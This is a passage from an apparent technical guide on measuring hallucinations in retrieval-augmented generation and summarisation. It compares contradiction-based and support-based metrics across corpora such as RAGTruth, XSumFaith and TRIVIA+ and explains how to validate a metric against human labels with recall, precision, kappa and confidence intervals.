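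Niu and colleagues found that baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. It made up 92.5% of the error text for question answering in RAGTruth's test set and 65.8% for summaries, according to figures in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026). Yamada and Arase measured errors in characters, which gives more weight to long errors. A conflict may be a single wrong number, while an invented detail often takes up a whole clause, so these shares are not directly comparable with shares of answers.

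When u is this large, a detector can have high overall recall and still miss most contradictions. Yamada and Arase built a detector that treats a word as an error if a model can't predict it from the source. In a hand-checked sample, it found 59 of 71 baseless words but only 9 of 41 conflicting ones. A contradiction metric has the opposite weakness, since it misses baseless content.

XSumFaith, the corpus by Maynez and colleagues, has an even larger share of unsupported errors. It covers 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four models and the BBC's own summary. For the best of the four models, 73.1% of summaries contained a hallucination and 16.9% contained an intrinsic one. That leaves 56.2% with only extrinsic hallucinations, so u is 56.2/73.1, or 77%. Across the four models, u ranges from 74% to 77%, and for the BBC's own summaries it is 90%. The BBC's summaries are the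 opening sentences of its articles, where journalists often put facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

Some intrinsic errors in this corpus are unsupported rather than contradicted, and some extrinsic errors could count as contradictions. For example, Maynez and colleagues call the first name in "Nigel Goldsmith" extrinsic because it isn't in the article. But the article names the candidate as Zac Goldsmith, so a reader could reasonably call "Nigel" a contradiction.

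In practice r_u is often above zero, because classifiers sometimes mistake unsupported text for a contradiction. Maynez and colleagues also ran an MNLI-trained classifier on the summaries. It labelled 20.0% of the BBC's own summaries as contradictions, although annotators had found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%. At least 12.6% of the summaries therefore got a contradiction label without an agreed intrinsic error. The annotators' figure may be low, because an error counted only if all three marked the same word, but many of the extra labels probably came from unsupported additions. Such mistakes raise recall on unsupported errors, but switching to a more accurate classifier could remove this benefit.

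The mix of errors differs between news datasets. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected labels for 2,250 summaries from XSum, the BBC dataset, and CNN/DM, which has longer summaries that stay closer to the article's wording. On XSum, the most common errors were information from outside the article and wrong people or things. On CNN/DM, they were wrong people or things and unclear or wrong references, such as a pronoun that refers to nobody. *FEQA* (2020) similarly found that conflicts with the article were more common in summaries from models trained on CNN/DM, and unsupported content in those from models trained on XSum.

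FRANK's published chart breaks errors into seven types, which don't translate directly into a value for u. Information from outside the article is clearly unsupported. But Pagnoni and colleagues also include sentences too ungrammatical to check, such as "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." The article neither supports nor contradicts such a sentence, so it too would pass a contradiction metric.

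In one recent corpus, most faulty answers contain a contradiction. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduce TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. Annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer took the label of its worst sentence, with "contradicted" ranking as worse than "not mentioned". A version of SelfCheckGPT caught 86.8% of the contradicted answers, 59.3% of those with only unsupported errors, and 83.5% of all faulty answers. Rearranging the recall formula gives u:

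> u = (r_c - overall recall) / (r_c - r_u) = (86.8 - 83.5) / (86.8 - 59.3) = 0.12

The ceiling for a contradiction metric is therefore 88%, probably because most of the questions have a definite answer in the text, so a wrong answer usually conflicts with it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also selected questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which may have favoured plainly wrong answers over correct ones with an invented detail added.

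| Corpus | Texts | Unit | u | Ceiling on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | answers by three models | answers | 12% | 88% |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B, all tasks | answers | 45% | 55% |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B, all tasks | answers | 46% | 54% |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B, all tasks | answers | 50% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | news summaries | characters | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| XSumFaith | summaries by four models | summaries | 74–77% | 23–26% |
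| XSumFaith | the BBC's own summaries | summaries | 90% | 10% |
| RAGTruth | question answering | characters | 92.5% | 7.5% |

The range is too wide for a developer to take u from a published corpus. The models that wrote these texts are also old, and current models may make a different mix of errors.

### Claims on the border

These values of u also depend on how annotators distinguish "unsupported" from "contradicted". The next table shows shortened examples from RAGTruth and the TRIVIA+ guidelines, with labels translated into the terms used here.

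| Source | Answer | Label | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant offers takeout. | It offers takeout and delivery. | unsupported | RAGTruth |
| The battle had the most casualties of the war. | It had over 50,000 casualties. | unsupported | TRIVIA+ |
| The share price is 39.53 (page dated 1 August). | The price today, 8 August, is 39.53. | contradicted | TRIVIA+ |
| The restaurant is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. | contradicted | RAGTruth |
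| The company will pick, pack and ship products. | The company handles fulfilment logistics. | supported | TRIVIA+ |

**Additions to a list.** As with the shop's opening hours, the label for "delivery" depends on whether the source's list is complete. RAGTruth's business data have no field for delivery, so "unsupported" is the right label. A developer who knows that a list is complete can say so in the judge's prompt.

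Blank fields cause a similar problem. Some models read the value "null" as "no", and would write that a restaurant has no outdoor seating when the data don't specify either way. Niu and colleagues label such claims as baseless because their data normally use "False" or "No" for a negative. This rule accounts for 1,642 of the corpus's 14,289 marked errors, and for 209 of GPT-4's 354 errors in business descriptions. Accepting "null" as "no" would therefore remove more than half of GPT-4's errors in those descriptions.

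**More precise numbers and dates.** A precise number is unsupported if it fits the source's vaguer statement, and contradicted if it doesn't. If the shop's documents gave a refund time of three to five days, a promise of four days would be unsupported and a promise of seven would be contradicted. The share price example is less clear. It counts as contradicted under the guidelines because the dates differ, but a price of 39.53 on 1 August doesn't rule out the same price a week later, so the claim is unsupported under the strict definition.

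**Changes in certainty.** Suppose the source states that refunds usually arrive within three days, and the bot promises a customer that theirs will. The source neither supports nor rules out that promise, so the claim is unsupported. An annotator might still call it a conflict because the bot dropped the caveat "usually". RAGTruth's "subtle conflict" category allows for this, since it covers wording that changes the source's meaning. The category also explains the label for the "crowded area", although a crowded restaurant can be in a crowded area. Some of RAGTruth's conflicts are therefore unsupported claims under the strict definition, so the true ceiling is lower than the table above suggests.

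An answer can state a cause that the source doesn't give. If the source says that the shop changed its courier and raised its shipping charge in May, the bot might write that the shop raised the charge because of the new courier. The source supports both events but not the link between them. If the source gave a different reason, such as fuel prices, many readers would see a contradiction, though a price rise can have two causes. Pagnoni and colleagues put wrong links of cause or time in a separate category, but that category doesn't distinguish invented links from contradicted ones.

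One summary says that the company "handles fulfilment logistics". No single phrase in the source confirms this, but the source describes picking, packing and shipping, which is what the term means. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should accept paraphrases, arithmetic and conclusions drawn from several parts of the text. A more literal judge might mark the claim "idk", as happened with the summary of the phone network described earlier.

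The guidelines let annotators look up general terms, but not particular people, events or dates. For example, one article quotes "Docter" on a new Toy Story film without giving his job. An answer that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer gets the label "not mentioned", even though a quick search would confirm it.

Annotators can easily miss errors of this kind. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version of RAGTruth's labels with 3,540 additional errors. In 676 cases, the original labels marked no error. Of the new errors, 39% are generalisations that the source doesn't support, 18% are inferences stated as fact, and 25% are inconsistencies in numbers or logic. In one of these inconsistencies, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives 100 passengers and 5 crew.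 The first two groups are mostly unsupported claims and the third contains real contradictions, so the revision would change u, but these categories don't show by how much.

### How far people agree on the labels

People agree more often on whether something is wrong than on what kind of error it is. Pagnoni and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each summary sentence in FRANK. Agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of error was only 0.39 for sentences that all three considered wrong. This matters for u, which depends entirely on the type of error. Combining votes helps in judging whether a sentence is factual, and the majority verdict agreed with an expert's at 0.86 on 201 sentences.

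In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact text that was wrong. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they look higher than kappa values would. In TRIVIA+, agreement among three annotators was 0.46. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, while a label chosen by two of them was correct 89% of the time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore collected two to six votes per answer.

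Rules for doubtful cases can bias u. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should choose "contradicted" when several labels seem equally good, which lowers u and raises the apparent ceiling. The SNLI annotators described earlier had no such rule, and they agreed least about the neutral label.

A modest change in the labels can have a large effect on the highest possible recall for a contradiction metric, even if the answers and the metric stay the same. Suppose a stricter reader of the 603 Llama 2 7B answers with a conflict decided that one in five contained only unsupported claims. That would move 121 answers to the other group, bringing it to 725 of the 1,207 faulty answers. As a result, u would rise from 50% to 60%, and the highest possible recall would fall from 50% to 40%.

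## Deciding whether unsupported claims should count

A contradiction metric that misses half of all faulty answers is seriously defective if unsupported claims are errors, but not if they are harmless. The metric can't determine which is the case, so a developer has to decide when choosing between a contradiction metric, a support metric and a three-label report, which lists the shares of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims.

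### How support metrics work

Ragas, a toolkit for testing RAG systems, has one of the simplest support metrics. According to Ragas's *Faithfulness*, an LLM splits the answer into claims and decides for each one whether the retrieved text implies it. The score is then:

> faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The shop's answer scores 1/4, or 0.25, the same as under DeepEval's faithfulness metric when "idk" is penalised. In the manual's example, the source calls Albert Einstein German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March scores 0.5, because one of its two claims is wrong. By the same formula, an answer that he was born in Ulm on 14 March also scores 0.5, because the source doesn't mention Ulm, even though he was born there.

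Descriptions of this metric are not always reliable. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes the score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the number of all statements. The shop's answer happens to score 0.25 under both formulas, because one of its four claims is supported and one is contradicted. Without the contradicted claim, the sentence about shipping, it would score 0.33 under Ragas's formula and 0 under Datadog's description. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the right formula but defines faithfulness as whether explanations reflect the true causes of a model's output, which is a different property with the same name.

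Ragas can also replace the LLM in the checking step with HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara. HHEM has only two labels, "consistent" and "hallucinated", and Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* defines "hallucinated" as not supported by the source. The score runs from 0 (no evidence for the text) to 1 (full support). In Vectara's *hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive*, a score of 0.5 or less counts as a hallucination. This table adds the relation between the two texts to some of Vectara's examples:

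| Source | Text to check | Relation | HHEM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | contradicted | 0.011 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | unsupported | 0.054 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | unsupported | 0.129 |
| I am in California | I am in United States. | supported | 0.647 |

The contradicted sentence has the lowest score, but a very low score doesn't reliably indicate contradiction. Vectara defines a score of 0 to mean that the source gives no evidence for the text, which can also be true of an unsupported claim.

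*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces small fact-checking models that have only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". Their training data include 21,000 pairs from ANLI, with "contradiction" and "neutral" both relabeled as "unsupported". *MiniCheck* explains that it drops the contradiction class because contradictions are rare in its benchmark.

Another 14,000 training pairs are synthetic. For some of them, GPT-4 wrote a document in which two sentences together establish a fact, then wrote a second version without one of those sentences. For the shop, the two sentences might be "We inspect returned shoes within two days" and "We send refunds the day after inspection". Together they support a refund within three days, but neither does so alone. These pairs teach a model to notice missing evidence rather than conflict.

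Merging the labels loses information, as one of the paper's examples shows. A summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The summary therefore nearly contradicts the source on weather, but the only available label is "unsupported".

Opik, a testing tool from the company Comet, uses an LLM judge instead. Its prompt, printed in Comet's *Hallucination*, forbids new information as well as contradictions. The manual's sample answer describes Paris as famous for the Eiffel Tower and its "rich cultural heritage", but the sample context mentions only the tower and other landmarks. A judge that follows the rule literally has to flag the mention of cultural heritage.

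Under the prompt's rules, an answer should also not contradict well-established facts. This rule can conflict with the others when the source is wrong. If the context gives Berlin as the capital of France, the answer "Paris" contradicts the context and "Berlin" contradicts general knowledge. Opik has no formula for combining claims. The manual lists the score as either 0 or 1, but the prompt calls for a number between them. The shop's answer could therefore get 0.75 from one judge and 1 from another.

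### When a support metric rejects correct answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of using a support metric to measure factual correctness. Many benchmarks for hallucination detectors pair questions with short reference answers, and an automatic method labels each model answer by comparing it with the reference. For example, the reference answer to a question about which city the River Yarra flows through is "Melbourne". A model answered that it was Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That is true, but the one-word reference can't support the part about Victoria.

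Valjakka and colleagues posed 300 questions from three datasets to three small open models and collected 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers using the factual-correctness test described earlier. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa (κ) of 0.81.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers with two prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to flag any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, they had to flag contradictions and false specific details, but not treat missing information as a contradiction. The next table shows some results, with 300 answers per row. Arrows show the change from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt.

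| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Agreement with people (κ) | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.31 → 0.78 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | 0.02 → 0.62 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | 0.71 → 0.76 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.22 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, while the human annotator flagged 153. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient under the same prompt, so changing the prompt made less difference to its results. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differ, so a developer can't assume that every judge will treat unsupported claims as the prompt instructs.

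The factual-correctness prompt helped most judges, but not all. With it, Llama-3-8B almost stopped raising false alarms on Mistral's answers but missed 117 of the 153 real errors.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. Across all 900 answers, agreement was 0.41 and 0.31 with the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.71 and 0.74 with the two factual-correctness prompts. Changing the definition of an error therefore affected agreement far more than changing the layout of the prompt.

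An NLI classifier did even worse as a strict support metric, which flagged an answer whenever the probability that the reference entailed it was below 0.5. People had judged 499 of the 900 answers correct, and the classifier flagged 468 of those. It missed only 6 errors, and false alarms made up 98% to 99% of its mistakes on each model's answers.

To test whether extra details were causing the false alarms, the researchers took 140 answers that both people had judged correct. They had another model delete everything except the core answer, without changing the remaining words. After a human check, they discarded two failed extractions. GPT-5-mini judged both versions of the other 138 answers with the faithfulness prompt. The false-positive rate, the share of correct answers it flagged, fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Deleting the extra material removed 45 false alarms and caused 4 new ones.

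This is good evidence that elaboration causes many of the false alarms, though some of the improvement may have come from length, since the average answer shrank from 48 words to 16 and the judges generally agreed less with people on longer answers. The remaining 23.2% must have other causes.

The results depend on what counts as an error. The human labels measured factual correctness, so a judge that correctly followed the faithfulness prompt would still seem to make mistakes. If people had labelled the answers for faithfulness, many of these false alarms would have counted as correct flags.

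The study also doesn't show that a pure contradiction metric would be enough, because the factual-correctness test catches false details that the reference doesn't mention, such as the invented founding date of Paris. The human annotators could look up such details, but a judge without a search tool has to rely on what it learned in training.

Valjakka and colleagues criticise only benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness. They accept that faithfulness is often the right goal for retrieval and summarisation, where the source is supposed to contain the evidence for the answer.

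### Should true additions count in retrieval?

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue that true claims added to the retrieved material should not count as hallucinations, even in a RAG system. They consider false claims a more serious problem than unfaithful ones, partly because retrieved passages can be wrong or incomplete.

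Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim is true in two parts:

> P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(not supported) × P(true if not supported)

For long answers, FRANQ uses a classifier to estimate whether the retrieved passages support a claim. If they do, it uses the probability the model assigned to the claim's words with the passages in its input. If they don't, it recalculates that probability with the passages removed. The idea is that an unsupported claim came from the model's own knowledge, so the model's confidence is evidence of whether the claim is true. FRANQ then adjusts these probabilities using a training set of claims labelled true or false.

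Suppose the source is just "Paris" and the answer adds that Paris is the capital of France. With invented probabilities of 0.05 for support, 0.95 for truth if supported and 0.99 for truth if unsupported, the result is:

> 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.99

A support metric would reject this claim, but FRANQ accepts it. The shop's text message might have the same 0.05 probability of support. If the model's confidence without the documents translates to 0.60, the result is:

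> 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62

But the model can't reliably determine whether this shop sends text messages, so its 0.60 may only reflect how common such messages are at other shops.

The test data for long answers also leave out many such claims. The researchers used GPT-4o with web search to label claims as true, false or unverifiable, then checked the false and unverifiable ones by hand. They kept only claims they could verify. The results therefore show how well the method separates true claims from false ones, but not how to treat claims that nobody can check.

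FRANQ addresses a weakness of support metrics: they depend on a correct source. In one test with short answers, the researchers rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors. The support classifier alone then did no better than chance at identifying which answers to reject. The model's confidence without the passages worked much better because it didn't depend on the corrupted text.

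### When the answer must rest on the source

The case for counting unsupported claims is strongest when the source is the only acceptable authority, as with company policy, because general knowledge can't establish what a company has promised its customers. Cubeo AI, whose software checks AI agents against a company's knowledge base, gives an example close to the shop's. In it, the knowledge base allows returns within 30 days in the original packaging. The answer repeats both conditions but adds that return shipping is free on all orders, which the knowledge base doesn't mention. One of the three claims is unsupported, so the error score is 0.33 and the answer fails.

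A contradiction metric would pass this answer. If the company charges for shipping, the customer gets the same false promise whether the knowledge base omits the price or lists it. The company may have to honour the promise or explain why it won't.

In medicine and law, a statement can be true in general but wrong for the case at hand. A model might remember the usual adult dose of a drug when the hospital's protocol sets a lower one for patients with kidney disease. If the search step misses that protocol, no retrieved text contradicts the usual dose. A legal assistant could similarly give a filing deadline from another jurisdiction. The user also needs to know where the claim came from, and can't check it against a source that doesn't contain it. This is why Eom and Biswas advise flagging both contradictions and unsupported claims in healthcare, although Datadog's detector can also flag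 contradictions alone.

Counting every unsupported statement as an error can still penalize harmless ones that need no source, such as a greeting or an offer of further help. Cubeo AI suggests raising the allowed error score slightly above zero if minor embellishments are acceptable, but this can let serious errors through. In an answer with ten claims, one false promise of free shipping scores only 0.10, the same as one harmless remark. It is safer to tell the judge which kinds of statement to ignore and to keep the limit at zero for prices, deadlines, doses and other details that people will act on.

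If unsupported claims count as hallucinations, the bot needs an acceptable way to say that it doesn't know. When the shop's documents don't cover refund times, it should say so or refer the customer to staff. Otherwise the metric will keep flagging the bot's guesses, and the developer will have no way to fix them.

### Reporting all three labels

A three-label report partly avoids this choice by counting contradicted and unsupported claims separately. For the shop's answer, it gives 25% supported, 25% contradicted and 50% unsupported. Readers can calculate a contradiction score or a support score from these figures, but they can't recover all three figures from either score alone.

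This is especially useful for comparing versions of a system. Suppose the shop updates its bot and gets these results:

| Version | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| New | 70% | 2% | 28% |

When a bot's share of contradicted claims falls by eight points and its share of unsupported claims rises by the same amount, a contradiction metric shows a large improvement, while a support metric shows no change. Reporting the two shares separately reveals this shift. The bot may have replaced false claims with harmless additions, or the search step may have stopped finding the pages that contradicted it. Reading some of the newly unsupported claims would help show which happened.

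DeepEval users can calculate the unsupported share by subtracting the faithfulness metric's stricter score from its default score:

> 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50

Both scores should use the same set of verdicts, because a second run might produce different ones. A program can count the "yes", "no" and "idk" verdicts. HHEM and *MiniCheck*'s models can't report the two scores separately, because they merge contradicted and unsupported claims.

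The split between contradicted and unsupported claims is less certain than their total, because people agree less about the type of an error than about whether there is one. The split also doesn't show whether an unsupported claim is true. Some tools measure that separately. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness*, for example, measures only support, and the company has other metrics that also check whether claims are factually correct.

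If a system has to pass or block each answer automatically before it reaches a customer, a report isn't enough. Someone must still decide what the system should do about unsupported claims.

### Three questions for choosing a metric

Whether unsupported claims should count depends first on whether the source is complete, meaning that it contains everything a good answer needs. A one-word reference such as "Melbourne" isn't complete. A news article usually is if the task is to summarise it. For a RAG system, the relevant source is the text that the search step retrieves, which may be much less than the full knowledge base. One way to check completeness is to write good answers to a sample of questions and see how many of their claims the retrieved text supports. If many lack support, a low support score may reflect a poor source or a poor search step as much as a poor answer.

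The decision also depends on whether the model may use outside knowledge. If it must rely only on the source, unsupported claims should count even when the source is incomplete, because the model should admit the gap. If outside knowledge is allowed, an unsupported claim isn't an error in itself. A contradiction metric can then catch conflicts with the source, but the developer still needs a separate check for false claims that the source doesn't address.

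Finally, ask which error costs more, passing a false claim or blocking a true one. Let q be the share of unsupported claims that are false, L the cost of letting a false one through and B the cost of blocking a true one. Blocking unsupported claims is cheaper on average when

> q × L > (1 - q) × B, or q > B / (B + L)

If a false promise costs the shop ten times as much as blocking a true statement, the shop should block unsupported claims when more than 1/11 of them (about 9%) are false. If both errors cost the same, the limit is 50%. The shop can estimate the false share, q, by checking a sample of unsupported claims by hand. If 12 of 40 sampled claims are false, the estimate is 30%, so blocking makes sense at the 9% limit but not at the 50% limit. Doing this separately for each kind of claim is better, because an invented price usually costs the shop more than a made-up pleasantry.

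These are typical answers for five uses:

| Use | Is the source complete? | May the model use outside knowledge? | Which error usually costs more? | Suggested metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz benchmark with short references | no | yes | either, since both distort the results | contradiction check plus a fact-check of added details |
| News summary | yes | usually no | passing a false claim | support metric |
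| Shop support bot | should be | no | passing a false promise | support metric, with all three labels reported |
| Medical or legal assistant limited to approved texts | often no | no | passing a false claim | support metric, with human review of gaps |
| Brainstorming with the user's notes | no | yes | blocking a useful idea | contradiction metric, with unsupported claims marked for the user |

For the shop's answer, the support metric would block the claims about the three-day refund and the text message as well as the one about free shipping. The developer could then use the three labels to decide what to fix. The shipping claim would have to be corrected to match the second document. For the other two, the developer would have to either add a new document that confirms them or stop the bot from making those promises.

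## How to test a metric against human labels

Before relying on a metric, the shop needs to know how often the metric's scores are correct for its own bot. Published results are a poor guide because a judge's rank can change widely from one benchmark to another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and twentieth on another.

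No standard procedure exists yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". But recent work on LLM judges supports a test in five steps:

1. Write a labelling rule that matches what the metric should measure.
2. Sample real answers from the bot, together with the documents it retrieved.
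3. Have two people label each answer as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and measure their agreement.
4. Choose the metric's threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest.
5. Report recall separately for contradicted and unsupported answers.

### Writing the rule

If the shop wants to know whether its documents support the answers, labelers must mark the promise of a text message as unsupported, even if they know that the shop sends texts. A wrong labeling rule can pass every later check. Valjakka and colleagues point out that people can agree closely about faithfulness without their labels measuring factual correctness.

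The rule should also cover borderline cases, such as whether to treat a list in the source as complete. An answer usually contains several claims, so the rule must also cover how to label the answer as a whole. A simple choice is to give the answer the worst label among its claims, as TRIVIA+ does.

*Tiny Moves* (2026) gave human raters the exact prompt its LLM judge received. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests only whether the judge applies the prompt as people would. If the prompt defines an error wrongly, the people and the judge may agree on the wrong labels. It is safer to write the rule for what counts as an error first and base the prompt on it.

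### Sampling real answers

The sample should come from the system that the metric will judge. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared LLM judges with human labels on humanitarian situation reports. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had an agreement (κ) of 0.76 with the human labels on reports written by professionals, but 0.47 on reports written by machines. Testing it only on the professionals' reports would have overstated how well it judges machine-written text.

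A random sample contains errors in their true proportions, but may contain very few. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 peer reviews of conference papers and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. At that rate, the shop would have to read about 1,750 answers to find 30 faulty ones.

A team can save money by labelling a larger share of flagged answers than of unflagged ones, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose the metric flags 500 of 10,000 answers. People label 100 flagged answers and find 80 faulty, then label 100 unflagged answers and find 4 faulty. Without weighting, recall appears to be 80/84, or 95%. But at those rates, about 400 of the 500 flagged answers are faulty, and so are about 380 of the 9,500 unflagged ones. The weighted estimate of recall is therefore 400/780, or about 51%. If the team labelled only flagged answers, it couldn't estimate recall.

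### Labelling each answer twice

The two people should work without seeing each other's labels or the metric's verdicts. They should also label whatever the shop plans to act on, usually a whole answer. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validated final labels for whole responses because a judge can get most of its small decisions right and still reach the wrong final label. If a judge gets 95% of its verdicts on claims right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every verdict right in only 36% of answers with 20 claims.

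How well people agree with each other limits what their labels can show about a metric. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether models held their position or gave way when challenged. Two people labelled 30 items and agreed with each other at a κ of 0.395, while the judge agreed with them at a κ of 0.405 to 0.469. The judge did about as well as another person would have, but the two people disagreed too often for their labels to show more than that.

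Agreement measured on a small sample is uncertain. Valjakka and colleagues reported a κ of 0.81, and even with 300 answers, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 0.88.

After measuring agreement, the two people can discuss the answers they disagree on or ask a third person to decide. If most disagreements are between "contradicted" and "unsupported", the shop should clarify the rule and relabel those answers before it tests the metric.

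### Tuning and testing on different answers

For metrics that produce a score, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* choosing the threshold with the largest value of recall minus the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the metric flags. They choose the threshold on labelled data that they don't use for the final test.

With few labelled answers, cross-validation wastes less data. The shop divides the answers into three parts, chooses a threshold on two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until it has tested on each part. All answers to the same question should stay in the same part. Otherwise the shop may tune the threshold on one answer and test it on a near-copy.

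A developer who rewords a judge model's prompt until the model does well on 100 labelled answers has tuned the prompt to those answers, and needs new labelled answers to test it.

### One metric, two verdicts

Suppose the shop's test set has 200 answers and the metric gives these results:

| Human label | Answers | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| At least one contradiction | 30 | 27 | 90% |
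| Only unsupported claims | 70 | 7 | 10% |

The last column gives the false-alarm rate and the recall for each type of error. Most other statistics need just two classes, so someone has to decide whether the 70 unsupported answers are errors. After that decision, an answer is either faulty or correct, and the usual definitions apply:

- **Recall** is the share of faulty answers that the metric flags.
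- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that are faulty.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct answers that the metric passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity.
- **Cohen's κ** is agreement corrected for chance: (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

If all errors count, the metric finds 34 of 100, so its recall is 0.34. It flags 39 answers in total, so its precision is 34/39, or 0.87. Its balanced accuracy is (0.34 + 0.95)/2 = 0.645.

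The metric matches the human labels on 34 faulty answers and 95 correct ones, or 64.5% of the total. People label half the answers faulty and the metric flags 19.5%, so the expected agreement by chance is 0.5 × 0.195 + 0.5 × 0.805 = 50%. κ is therefore (0.645 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.29.

If only contradictions count, the shop can either leave out the 70 unsupported answers or treat them as correct:

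| Statistic | All errors count | Only contradictions count, unsupported left out | Only contradictions count, unsupported treated as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.645 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| κ | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The flags and answers are the same in both columns, but the balanced accuracy is poor in the first (0.645) and excellent in the second (0.925). A seller could truthfully advertise the higher figure, but a customer who counts unsupported claims as errors would get the lower one.

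The recall of 0.90 is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on only 30 answers. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, using the central limit theorem, gives 0.79 to 1.01, although recall can't exceed 1. If the metric had caught all 30 contradictions, the interval would have zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals are usually much too narrow for small samples. The Wilson interval suits small samples better. For 27 out of 30, it runs from 0.74 to 0.97, so the metric might miss one contradiction in four. For 270 out of 300, it would run from 0.86 to 0.93.

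Small samples also make it hard to choose between metrics. Suppose a second metric catches 24 of the 30 contradictions. The first metric catches four that the second misses, and the second catches one that the first misses. McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare prompts, uses only these five answers. If the metrics were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 38% of the time, so the test gives little reason to prefer the first metric.

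### What each statistic hides

A metric that flags every answer has a recall of 1, because recall doesn't count false alarms. A metric that flags only one answer has a precision of 1 if that answer is faulty, however many other errors it misses. The F1 score doesn't count the correct answers a metric passes, so if 80% of the test answers are faulty, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.89.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in real tests. On two dialogue datasets with very uneven labels, two metrics classified every response as a hallucination. Their correct classifications overlapped heavily with those of better metrics, which created what the paper calls a "mirage" of success.

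The opposite problem arises when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the bot's answers in public use contradict their source and the rest are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, the metric flags 18 of the 20 that contradict their source and 49 of the 980 correct ones. The next table compares these results with those from the test set, leaving out unsupported answers.

| Statistic | Test set (30 of 130 contradicted) | Public use (20 of 1,000 contradicted) |
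|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| κ | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The metric is equally good in both columns, but in public use nearly three in four of its flags are false alarms, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative, because a metric that never flags anything would score 0.98.

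Balanced accuracy does have an advantage when a developer wants to compare bots. As Collot and colleagues show, a metric shrinks the real difference between two error rates by a fixed factor:

> measured difference = (recall - false-alarm rate) × real difference

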